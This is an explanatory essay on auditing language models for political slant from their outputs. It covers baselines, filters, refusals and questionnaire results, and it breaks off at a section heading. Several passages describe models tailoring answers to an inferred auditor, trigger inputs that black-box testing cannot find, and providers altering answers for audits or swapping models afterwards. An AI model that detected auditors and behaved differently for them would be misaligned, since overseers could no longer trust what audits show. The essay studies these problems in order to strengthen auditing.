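# Can Generative Models Be Audited for Embedded Ideology from Their Outputs?

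## Models, products and the meaning of embedded ideology

An ideology audit tests whether a generative model's text or images lean towards one political or cultural side. A generative model is a large neural network that has learned patterns from human writing or pictures and uses them to produce new material on request. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Researchers, journalists and developers carry out these audits, and governments have also taken an interest. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies to include a requirement for ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models.

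Most auditors perform output audits, in which they send chosen inputs to a system and draw conclusions only from what it returns. But a slanted answer can have several causes, and the text alone doesn't show which one produced it.

### One question, from keyboard to screen

When someone asks a chatbot "Should we have a carbon tax?", the model receives more than the question. The company's software first adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that may set a tone, rule out a topic or tell the model to stay out of political arguments. The software may also add stored information about the user (for example, that she runs a haulage firm), the earlier part of the conversation, and some pages from a web search. Some products then pass all of this through an input filter, a separate component that can block or rewrite it.

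The model receives one long string of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampling rule picks a token, the software appends it to the string, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because the sampling rule usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. An output filter may then check the answer and cut or replace it before the user sees it.

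Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes much the same chain to distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the product, which is the service people use. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that anyone can run it. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers check both questions and answers, and they interrupt or overwrite replies about Taiwan's political status or the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Running the published weights at home avoids those filters but not all of the censorship, because the developer also trained some of it into the network. A user who sees an answer about Taiwan vanish from the app can therefore conclude that the product is censored, but learns little about the model.

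### Pretraining and post-training

The model's contribution to an answer comes from training, which has two broad phases. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The developer chooses this text, which includes many people arguing about topics such as carbon taxes, some kinds of people far more often than others. Nobody writes explicit rules about those topics at this stage. The resulting network can continue almost any document in almost any voice.

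Post-training turns this network into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind they preferred more likely.

Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge, so it does not add a separate layer that one could remove to find out what the model "really" thinks. The model was not neutral before post-training either, because pretraining had already built the norms and omissions of its data into those weights.

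Pretraining and later training may contribute unequally to a model's political lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put political statements to 11 models, some only pretrained and others further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models generally scored further left. Scores often changed with the wording of the prompt, however, so this result is only a hint about when models acquire their lean.

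### Slanted compared with what?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of ideology as a set of beliefs about how society should be ordered and how to bring that order about. Slant is a measured lean of outputs towards one side, relative to a stated baseline, and outputs can be slanted even if the model has no beliefs.

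Faulborn and colleagues give a formula that shows how such a measurement works. Take a list of left-wing statements and a list of right-wing ones. For each list, subtract the share of statements that the model's answers reject from the share that they endorse, and call the results $B_{left}$ and $B_{right}$. Then

$$\text{slant} = \frac{B_{right} - B_{left}}{2},$$

which runs from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). If a model endorses 80% of the left-wing statements and rejects 10%, $B_{left}$ is 0.7. If it endorses 30% of the right-wing ones and rejects 60%, $B_{right}$ is −0.3, and the slant comes out at −0.5.

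The arithmetic is harmless, but interpreting a score of zero involves a political judgment. A model that endorses every statement on both lists scores zero, and so does one that stays neutral on every statement, although their users would have very different experiences. It is also not obvious that zero is neutral. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, complain that the existing literature measures distance from the zero point of a political test, or from the spread of public opinion, without arguing that either is neutral. According to Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, political scientists tend to avoid the phrase "political bias" because bias in statistics means distance from the truth, and there is no agreed truth here.

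In practice auditors reach for one of four baselines, often without announcing which.

The centre of public opinion is the most intuitive baseline. By this standard, an answer is slanted if it sits to the left or right of the typical voter. But the centre differs between countries and shifts over decades, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderate views are themselves a political position. Few people may hold the central view. If 45% of a country strongly favours a policy, 45% strongly opposes it and the rest are indifferent, the "central" answer matches the views of only 10% of people.

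An auditor can instead compare the model's answers with the full spread of views in a named population. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with 1,540 survey questions that Americans had answered. They found that each of six models was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63% of the questions. This comparison shows whom the models resemble, but not whom they ought to resemble.

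Equal treatment depends on whether an answer gives two opposing camps the same space, quality of argument and willingness to help, regardless of the views of any population. Stray and colleagues measure this by the approval an answer earns from readers on each side, $s_1$ and $s_2$. They discard every answer for which some alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap $|s_1 - s_2|$. Without the first step, they could select an answer that both sides dislike equally, such as a flat refusal. A variant of equal treatment requires proportionality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses a definition of neutrality, modelled on Wikipedia's policy, that requires an article to present significant viewpoints proportionally and avoid exaggerating fringe ones, so somebody has to decide which viewpoints are fringe.

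The last baseline is factual accuracy: an answer is slanted if it bends or hides the facts in one side's favour.

Suppose the chatbot answers the carbon tax question like this: "Burning fossil fuels is warming the planet. Supporters of a carbon tax say it cuts emissions cheaply; opponents say it raises household bills. Voters have to weigh the two." The reply meets the standard of accuracy, and it treats supporters and opponents of the tax equally, with one argument each. But if the two camps are instead people who accept that humans are warming the climate and people who deny it, the reply fails the test of equal treatment, because it gives the deniers nothing. Adding a sentence on their behalf would fix that but make the reply inaccurate. If 70% of the population in question wants the tax, the even split misrepresents that population's views. The reply can't be judged against the centre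 of opinion, because it takes no position that could be placed on a scale.

In his memorandum, Vought asks for two of these things at once, calling them "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". They are compatible on most questions but may conflict when a factual dispute has become partisan. Hagendorff (2025) uses such cases to make a much broader claim in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. Developers train models to be honest, which puts the models at odds with denial of climate change or vaccine efficacy, positions more common on the far right. They also train models to be harmless and fair, which Hagendorff counts as left-wing values, while their guidelines omit loyalty, authority and tradition. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained this way must lean left, and that calling the lean a defect means arguing against honesty and harmlessness.

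The part about honesty is partly right, but it covers only questions that have a factual answer, and whether to tax carbon isn't such a question. The part about harm and fairness describes what companies have chosen to write into their guidelines, and they could choose otherwise. Stray and colleagues also have evidence against calling the lean inevitable. They had GPT-5.4, a model with ordinary post-training, write one short paragraph for each side on 20 divisive American issues, and the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. The default answers of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models in the study did get more approval from liberals. The lean is therefore common but avoidable, at least on questions of value.

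### What an auditor may want to know

Choosing a baseline settles what counts as slant, but not what the slant is a property of. People who commission audits differ on what they want examined.

A newspaper or an election regulator mostly cares about what the product gives its users in a particular country and month, with all the filters and stored user data switched on. It doesn't need to know which component shaped the answers, but it does need to look at many answers together. Fisher and colleagues note that refusals which look even-handed individually can add up to a bias if they fall on one side only. For example, a chatbot is slanted if it declines to criticise one party's leaders but readily criticises the other's.

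A company that wants to build its own service on a model, by contrast, needs to know what the model is disposed to say across contexts, including wordings, languages and users that nobody has tested yet. It will replace the system prompt and filters with its own, and it typically reaches the model through a programming interface (API). One set of answers from the public chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in the company's service.

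A model's slant may come from the data, the raters' preferences, a line in the system prompt or a law that the developer has to obey. Walker and Timoneda's *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?* (2025) compared GPT's answers in the languages of countries with contrasting political attitudes, and concluded that ideological bias can originate in both the training data and the filtering algorithm. The cause matters to anyone who wants to repair a slant or assign blame for it. The American rule makes blame central by forbidding developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them. Whether a slant was intentional depends on what people in the company meant to do. Vought's memorandum seems to recognise this, since it lets agencies ask vendors about pretraining and post-training, system prompts,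 filters, changes by resellers and adjustments made to satisfy foreign governments, as well as for the results of bias tests.

These aims require different evidence. The same output can be consistent with several causes, so an auditor cannot always tell from outputs which aim the evidence serves.

### Can a model hold an ideology at all?

The word "embedded" suggests that ideology is already inside the model before an auditor looks for it, which not all researchers accept.

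Aldahoul and colleagues defend the modest claim that a model's answers to repeated political questions form fairly stable patterns, which can be placed on the same scales that political scientists use to place members of Congress by their votes. They gave 43 models bills, court cases and survey questions, and found that identical prompts produced nearly identical answers. This was a fairly undemanding test, because they had set the randomness of sampling to zero. Stronger evidence is that their conclusions broadly held when they reworded the prompts or dropped the instruction to answer as a voter, judge or legislator. There is also some evidence from inside the networks. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that political perspectives correspond to linear gradients in a model's internal activations. This shows that the network represents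 left and right, but not that it leans either way, since a model would need such a representation to write a convincing speech for either side.

A stricter definition of ideology challenges this view. Faulborn and colleagues follow the classic political science account, in which an ideology is a stable and coherent set of ideas, so a model that argues for both sides has none. Many models would not meet this definition. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. But they also note that fewer than 20% of voters in foundational studies held ideologically consistent views. It would be odd to require more consistency of a model than most voters show.

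Other writers think it is a mistake to look for a holder of beliefs. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a means for people to draw on what other people have recorded, and that treating them as intelligent agents misconceives them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* develops this idea, describing a language model as a compressed, selective summary of a vast body of text that contains nothing worth calling intention. If so, ideology is a pattern in the discourse that the model reproduces. The literary theorist Leif Weatherby holds a bolder form of this view. Jacobin's *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023) argued that such systems bring ideology to the surface quantitatively. According to Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, Weatherby's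 later book treats models as latent "ideologies" and as a kind of map of a culture. Asking what a model believes would then be like asking what a library believes, though a library's collection can still be lopsided, and people chose what went into it. The comparison is weakest when it comes to post-training, which gives the assistant one recognisable manner out of the many voices in its data.

Törnberg and Schimmel locate the ideology in the exchange between the model and the person asking. They added a sentence to their survey questions in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, this reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to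 the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. They conclude that a model's political bias is a profile of its responses to different askers rather than a single fixed position.

This view is closer to the first than it looks, because a regular way of varying answers with the listener is itself a stable property of the network. Aldahoul and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe each model as a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions. The remaining dispute is whether any of these patterns should count as the model's own position. The obvious candidate is the answer to a bare question that doesn't say who is asking, though the model may adapt that answer to a presumed listener too. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely author of such a question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

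## What outputs can establish in principle

An auditor who finds that 60% of a chatbot's answers lean left has measured the result of a process with many steps. To draw conclusions about the model, or about who caused the lean, she has to infer what happened in the earlier steps. More testing often makes that inference safer, but in some cases no amount would help, because quite different arrangements inside the product would produce exactly the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity identified if complete knowledge of the observable data would be enough to determine it. It therefore helps to ask, before sending any prompts, what an auditor could conclude if she could send an unlimited number.

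### Two products that look the same

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) has a compact notation for the chain. A model $M$ takes an input $x$ and draws an answer $y$ from a probability distribution. A filter $G$ then turns this into $y'$, the answer on the user's screen:

$$y \sim M(y \mid x), \qquad y' = G(y).$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives. The auditor controls only the question within it and sees only $y'$.

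Suppose an auditor asks two products for a short opinion on rent control, thousands of times each, and every answer leans either left or right. The first product has no filter, and its model leans left 60% of the time. The second product's model is evenly split, but a hidden filter discards a third of its right-leaning drafts at random and makes the model try again until a draft passes. Out of 600 drafts from this model, 300 lean left and 300 lean right. The filter removes 100 of the right-leaning ones, which leaves 300 to 200, the same 60:40 split as the first product.

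She can't tell from the text of the answers which product is which, though she might be able to tell from how long they take, because the extra drafts cause a delay. A real filter would probably react to particular words rather than discard drafts at random, but she would need to know what the unfiltered answers looked like to notice that those words were missing.

If $p$ is the model's own share of left-leaning answers and $d$ is the fraction of right-leaning answers that the filter discards, the visible left share is

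$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

The auditor knows $q$ but not $p$ or $d$. A visible left-leaning share of 60% fits an unfiltered model with $p = 0.6$, and it also fits an even model with $d = 1/3$. It fits a model that leans right two times out of three if a filter discards two-thirds of its right-leaning answers. If the filter instead discards half of the left-leaning answers, the model must lean left 75% of the time. Without some knowledge of the filter, the auditor can't tell from the visible 60% which way the model leans. A hidden line in the system prompt causes the same problem, because it changes $x$ without the auditor's knowledge.

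Outputs can mislead an auditor even without a filter. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples that a product's sampling rule produces. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, and the product always picks the most likely word, users see "Yes" every time. An auditor who sets the sampling randomness to zero will see the same result, and may mistake a mild lean for a fixed opinion.

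Suppose two companies' products both give left-leaning answers on rent control 60% of the time, the first because of how its model was trained and the second because of a filter added to an even-handed model. A newspaper that reports the 60% figure will be right about both products. But a company that licensed the model without the filter would get a left-leaning model from the first company and an even-handed one from the second, and someone assigning blame would have to look at the first company's training and the second company's filter. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a parallel result about ability, that no test of behaviour can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

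### Refusals as missing data

An auditor can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but can't tell from the answers whether a filter has discarded a response and drawn another. Suppose the auditor sends 100 prompts and gets 50 left-leaning answers, 30 right-leaning answers and 20 refusals, so that 62.5% of the 80 answers lean left. If the chatbot had also answered the other 20 prompts, the left-leaning share could have been anywhere from 50% (if all 20 leaned right) to 70% (if all 20 leaned left). The width of that range, 20 percentage points, equals the refusal rate.

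Unlike the uncertainty from refusals, sampling error shrinks as she sends more prompts. With 80 answers, the usual 95% margin around 62.5% is about 11 points either way. If she sends 10,000 prompts and the proportions stay the same, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. The range due to refusals is still 50% to 70%, because a fifth of the answers are still missing (2,000 instead of 20).

Refusals are missing data only for some questions. A tally of 50 left-leaning answers, 30 right-leaning answers and 20 refusals completely describes what the product did. It is incomplete only for someone who wants to know which way the chatbot would lean if it always answered, and that question may not have a definite answer. If a filter blocked a finished reply, that reply existed and somebody may be able to look it up. If the model itself declined, there was no left- or right-leaning answer to recover,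 and the range describes a hypothetical chatbot that doesn't refuse.

Auditors often drop refusals before scoring. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes them and, as a check, repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that item. If the 100 prompts above were all repeats of one item, this rule would turn every refusal into a left-leaning answer and produce 70%, the top of the range. Dropping the refusals gives 62.5%. Both procedures are reasonable to try, but each relies on a guess about unseen answers.

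Sometimes the result depends on what we guess about the missing answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) told models the user's politics and measured how far their answers to survey questions moved, on a five-point scale, between a liberal user and a conservative one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered almost everything. Its gap was 0.679 points, and filling in the missing answers with the most extreme values in either direction gave a range of only 0.676 to 0.682. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave usable answers to both users in just 79% of the comparisons. Its gap was similar, at 0.615, but the same method gave a range of −0.045 to 1.146, so the data alone can't quite rule out that its answers moved slightly away from the user's politics.

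Readers don't have to assume the worst case about the missing answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted them all as neutral, Haiku's gap was still 0.551. The range is useful mainly because it separates the evidence in the answers from the analyst's assumptions.

Scoring the refusals doesn't solve the problem either. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) ran 154 refusals through seven tools for detecting biased text, four of which were language models acting as judges. Prompts about North Koreans had been refused more often than prompts about Americans, but none of the tools detected this. Each tool scores one response at a time, and the disparity is visible only when sets of responses are compared. The tools that could separate biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals usually made the group whose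 prompts were refused more often look better treated. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias of the completed answers, which is also consistent with the arithmetic above.

### Prompts that nobody tried

An auditor can count refusals, but she can't detect slanted answers to questions she never asked. For example, a chatbot might be even-handed about national tax policy in formal English but slanted about a mayoral election, or when asked in another language.

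Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, mathematically analyzes a model that behaves well except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in use. These triggers can arise without anyone planting them, as in Srivastava's example of a driverless car tested almost entirely without snow and then bought by someone in a snowy region. If each test prompt independently hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, then $m$ prompts miss every trigger with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For a trigger that turns up once in 1,000 prompts, an auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Even then, the auditor could easily dismiss a single odd answer as a fluke.

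The paper also proves a floor under the average error of any estimate made this way:

$$\text{error} \geq \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of triggers in real use and $L$ is the difference in behaviour on and off the trigger. Imagine a model that slants every answer when triggered and none otherwise, so that $L = 1$, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 5 real ones contain the trigger. The auditor wants to estimate how often users get slanted answers. The truth is 20% for this model and 0% for a clean one. After 1,000 test prompts, any method she uses will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two.

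Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered at random among all possible prompts. That assumption is pessimistic for political slant, which would presumably cluster around topics an auditor can guess, such as elections, migration or the provider's owner. Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can depend on a secret key so that no feasible number of queries would find it. How well auditors detect cruder planted slants has to be tested by experiment.

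### Providers that answer the auditor differently

So far we have assumed that the provider treats the auditor like any other user. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a counterexample that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of adverts for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam adverts it found, which was cheaper than checking adverts systematically.

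People who audit chatbots are easy to recognise because they tend to send hundreds of survey-like questions. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment showed that models can guess who writes such questions.

Very little tampering is needed to pass a test. The formal results of Godinot and colleagues concern yes-or-no decisions about two groups, but they carry over to simple political tests. Take 400 requests for a satirical poem, 200 about politicians from each party, and compare how often the chatbot agrees to write one. If the gap between the parties exceeds the auditor's tolerance, the provider has to change at least

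$$(\text{gap} - \text{tolerance}) \times (\text{size of the smaller group})$$

answers to pass. An excess of one percentage point takes $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ answers.

The auditor can guard against altered answers by mixing in check queries to which she already knows the product's genuine answers, perhaps from an ordinary user's account. If five of the 400 queries are checks and the provider alters two answers, she has only about a 2.5% chance of catching it, even if it can't tell which queries are checks. A chatbot's answers also vary by chance, so a mismatch proves little.

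Check queries also have to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects an honest system to look like can always appear both fair and honest. The provider can choose answers that pass both tests, as long as such answers exist. This is a problem for political audits that use published questionnaires, because the provider can read them too.

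A provider could also behave well during the audit and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) require only that the new model repeat the old answers to the audit questions, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the change. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no choice of questions protects better than random sampling. Protection then depends only on the share of possible questions the auditor has covered. If she has covered 10% of the questions about each group, the gap between the groups after the change can still lie anywhere in a range 1.8 wide, out of a possible 2. A chatbot can receive a practically endless number of prompts, so her coverage is close to zero and an audit guarantees almost nothing about the next version.

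In the 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues propose one partial remedy, which hides the auditor's questions among many others. The provider first commits to answers for a much larger set of candidate questions, and the auditor then retrieves the ones she wants by a cryptographic method that conceals her choice. The provider has to doctor answers across the whole set to be confident of passing, and by the paper's calculations this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The method helped little when one group made up only about 8% of the data. It also requires the provider's cooperation, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than a newspaper.

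Some discrepancies between outputs have innocent causes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a dishonest provider might evade a check on which model it serves, such as detecting benchmark questions or randomly mixing the outputs of two models. It also notes that providers may reroute requests to another model because the usual one is busy. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tries to detect such substitutions from returned text alone, warns that anyone who compares a service with a single reference copy can mistake ordinary deployment choices for fraud. If an auditor's account and a voter's account get systematically different answers, the auditor has shown that the two received different treatment, but not why.

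### Is querying enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. There are too many possible inputs to cover, auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a finite number of queries can reveal failures but never rule them out. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activations and train the model further, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

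In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users who say they are liberal or conservative. With queries alone, she can only collect responses and look for pandering. With access to the internals, she could also check whether the network represents the user's politics. If it didn't, she would have much stronger evidence that it can't pander on that basis.

The logic is sound, but the test would rarely give that reassuring result. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", a capable model will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. Finding the representation doesn't show that it affects the answers. To test that, the auditor would have to examine the model's behaviour again, or intervene on the representation and observe what changes.

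Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. They argue that evidence from queries can be definitively attributed to the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, a lopsided training set may not produce a lopsided chatbot. Querying also does not expose trade secrets, and the same test still works after the provider changes its technology.

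This is the better argument for a regulator who wants to know what a product shows voters. Voters encounter the product's behaviour, and inspecting the weights would miss the effects of the filter and system prompt. The argument holds only if the auditor's prompts resemble those of voters and the provider treats the auditor as it treats voters. It doesn't extend to the model or to causes, and Cen and Alur don't claim that it does. They say outright that querying can't reveal developers' intentions.

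They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it, and decides in advance how often she is prepared to reject it wrongly. The hypothesis then determines how much access she needs. In the rent control example, a few hundred queries would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the product gives as many right-leaning answers as left-leaning ones. No number of queries could test the same hypothesis about the model without its filter, because the even model and the left-leaning one produce the same data.

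### What further access would settle

An unfiltered endpoint, which returns the model's answers before any filtering, would distinguish the two models in that example, because one would give 60:40 and the other 50:50. The auditor would have to keep the system prompt and sampling rule the same so that only the filtering changed. She would also have to trust that the endpoint serves the same model as the public product.

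Filter logs would be nearly as useful, since the filtered product's logs would record 100 discarded drafts for every 500 answers shown. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives a small real example from safety filtering. In a set of harmless test prompts, the external filter blocked 24 and the model refused another 3. Someone without the logs could have counted 27 refusals and attributed them all to the model.

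Logs that keep the blocked text would also narrow the range in the refusal example. Suppose a filter caused 15 of the 20 refusals by blocking 10 left-leaning drafts and 5 right-leaning ones. Only 5 answers would remain unknown, and the left share would be between 60% and 65%.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model herself, as often as she likes, without the provider seeing her questions. That removes the problem of special treatment, provided the product uses the same weights. She could also train the model further to stop it refusing. But as Mahran points out, changing the weights creates a different system, so its new answers wouldn't necessarily be the ones the original was withholding.

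An auditor who has the weights still doesn't know which prompts to try. Srivastava proves that an auditor with a reasonably accurate probe of the model's internals can estimate how the model will behave in use, with or without a trigger. The proof also assumes she has a sample of real-world inputs, and much of her advantage comes from that sample. If triggers are common in use, an auditor with the same sample and no access to the internals would soon find them by running those inputs through the product. Records of what people ask may therefore be as useful to her as the weights, if privacy allows her to see them.

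Documents and data are the best evidence of where a slant came from. Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice. The American procurement rule includes a test of intent, which requires this kind of evidence. Instructions to raters to mark down one party's arguments would be evidence of intent, but a thousand left-leaning answers would not, since the same answers could have come from a model whose developer never thought about politics.

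## Questionnaires with fixed answers

The easiest option for an auditor who can only query a system is to give it a questionnaire already written for people. A computer can score the answers, and many of these surveys have thousands of human respondents to compare the model with. Much of the early evidence that chatbots lean left came from such questionnaires.

### From answers to a position

The Political Compass Test is a free online quiz launched in 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The auditor sends the model one proposition at a time with the four answers, usually with an instruction to pick exactly one, a format known as forced choice. She then enters the model's answers on the quiz's website, which returns two coordinates between −10 and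 +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The website keeps its scoring rule secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the results. Eighteen propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one and the last affects neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47. Reversing three answers about economics can therefore move a model's economic coordinate by more than 3 points.

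Voting-advice questionnaires compare the user with real parties instead of using abstract axes. The user agrees or disagrees with a few dozen policy statements, and the tool reports how well the answers match each party's positions. An auditor can give the same statements to a model and see which parties its answers match most closely.

Opinion surveys allow a finer comparison because they record how a whole group's answers are spread. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into prompts. For each question, they took the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, dropped the "refused" option and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They could then compare the model's spread of answers with the spread among Democrats, Republicans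 or other groups of Americans.

Take a statement such as "The government should reduce income differences", with these invented figures:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Democrats | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that respects the order of the answers, so that "agree" counts as closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" does. They chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement along the scale that would turn one spread into the other. If $F(k)$ is the share of answers that fall in the first $k$ of $N$ options, the distance between spreads $P$ and $Q$ is

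$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|.$$

Dividing by $N-1$ makes the largest possible distance 1, which occurs when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last.

The model's running totals are 70%, 90% and 100%, and the Democrats' are 40%, 70% and 90%. The gaps of 30, 20 and 10 points add up to 60 points, or 0.6, so the distance is $0.6/3 = 0.20$. The Republicans' running totals are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the gaps are 60, 60 and 40 points and the distance is $1.6/3 = 0.53$.

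The model is therefore much closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but it is also more one-sided than Democrats are. It agrees with the statement 90% of the time, while Democrats agree 70% of the time. The parties are 0.33 apart, and the model is another 0.20 beyond Democrats in the same direction, which puts it 0.53 from Republicans. An auditor who reported only that the model was "closest to Democrats" would be right, but readers would probably assume that it answers like a typical Democrat.

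Real models do this too. Santurkar and colleagues found that one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, a higher rate than any large group of Democrats would show. In *IssueBench* (2025), which scores models' free writing, Democrats are almost evenly divided on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, while every model's writing opposes it, with scores around −0.5.

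A model can also get a small distance by answering at random. One that picked each of the four answers 25% of the time would be 0.17 from both parties. This is closer to Democrats than the model in the table, even though the random model has no lean. Random answering may be part of the reason why ada, an early OpenAI model without post-training, came out closer than text-davinci-003 to every ideological group in the Pew data, from very conservative to very liberal. Publishing the whole spread of answers is safer than publishing a single distance.

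### The left-of-centre result

Most models tested this way score left of centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. About 96% of the models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass.

The compass's zero point is not necessarily neutral, though, and Debevc and colleagues note that its propositions have barely changed since 2001. The studies that compare models with actual voters and parties are therefore more informative.

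Aldahoul and colleagues used 46 policy questions from a large 2022 American election survey to place models and human respondents on a single scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero, on the Democratic side, though the Grok models made by Elon Musk's company xAI were the most conservative on average. The models looked more moderate when the researchers compared them with legislators and judges.

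*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire, to compare models with the parties in a recent federal election. The models matched left-leaning parties best, and the larger models did so more strongly.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used parliamentary motions instead of questionnaires written by experts. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, removed the persuasive preambles, and told models to vote for or against each one. The models could also abstain on the Spanish motions. Political scientists have already rated most of the parties in these parliaments on an economic and a cultural scale. Chen and colleagues trained a regression to predict those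 ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes.

The models were close to the progressive parties in Norway and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain. In the Netherlands they were centre-left on economics but not especially progressive on culture. They scored about 5 to 6 on a cultural scale where higher numbers mean more traditional and nationalist, while the Dutch progressive parties score 1 to 2. A single label such as "left-liberal" would have hidden this difference between economics and culture. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, so the study is better evidence that the pattern appears in different countries than that it holds for the latest models.

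A model's political lean also varies by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, but some generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

The "libertarian" half of the compass result is less secure than the "left" half. Sakhawat and colleagues compared scores across their three quizzes and found that the economic scores agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9. But the compass's social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to authority, and a strong one (0.72) with its measure of cultural progressivism. They also tested Llama-3-8B before and after training it to follow instructions. Its social score on the compass moved 3.29 points towards the authoritarian end, while its authority score on SapplyValues did not change. A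 "libertarian" score on the compass therefore probably reflects a model's cultural values more than any view about the power of the state.

### Forced answers and changed wording

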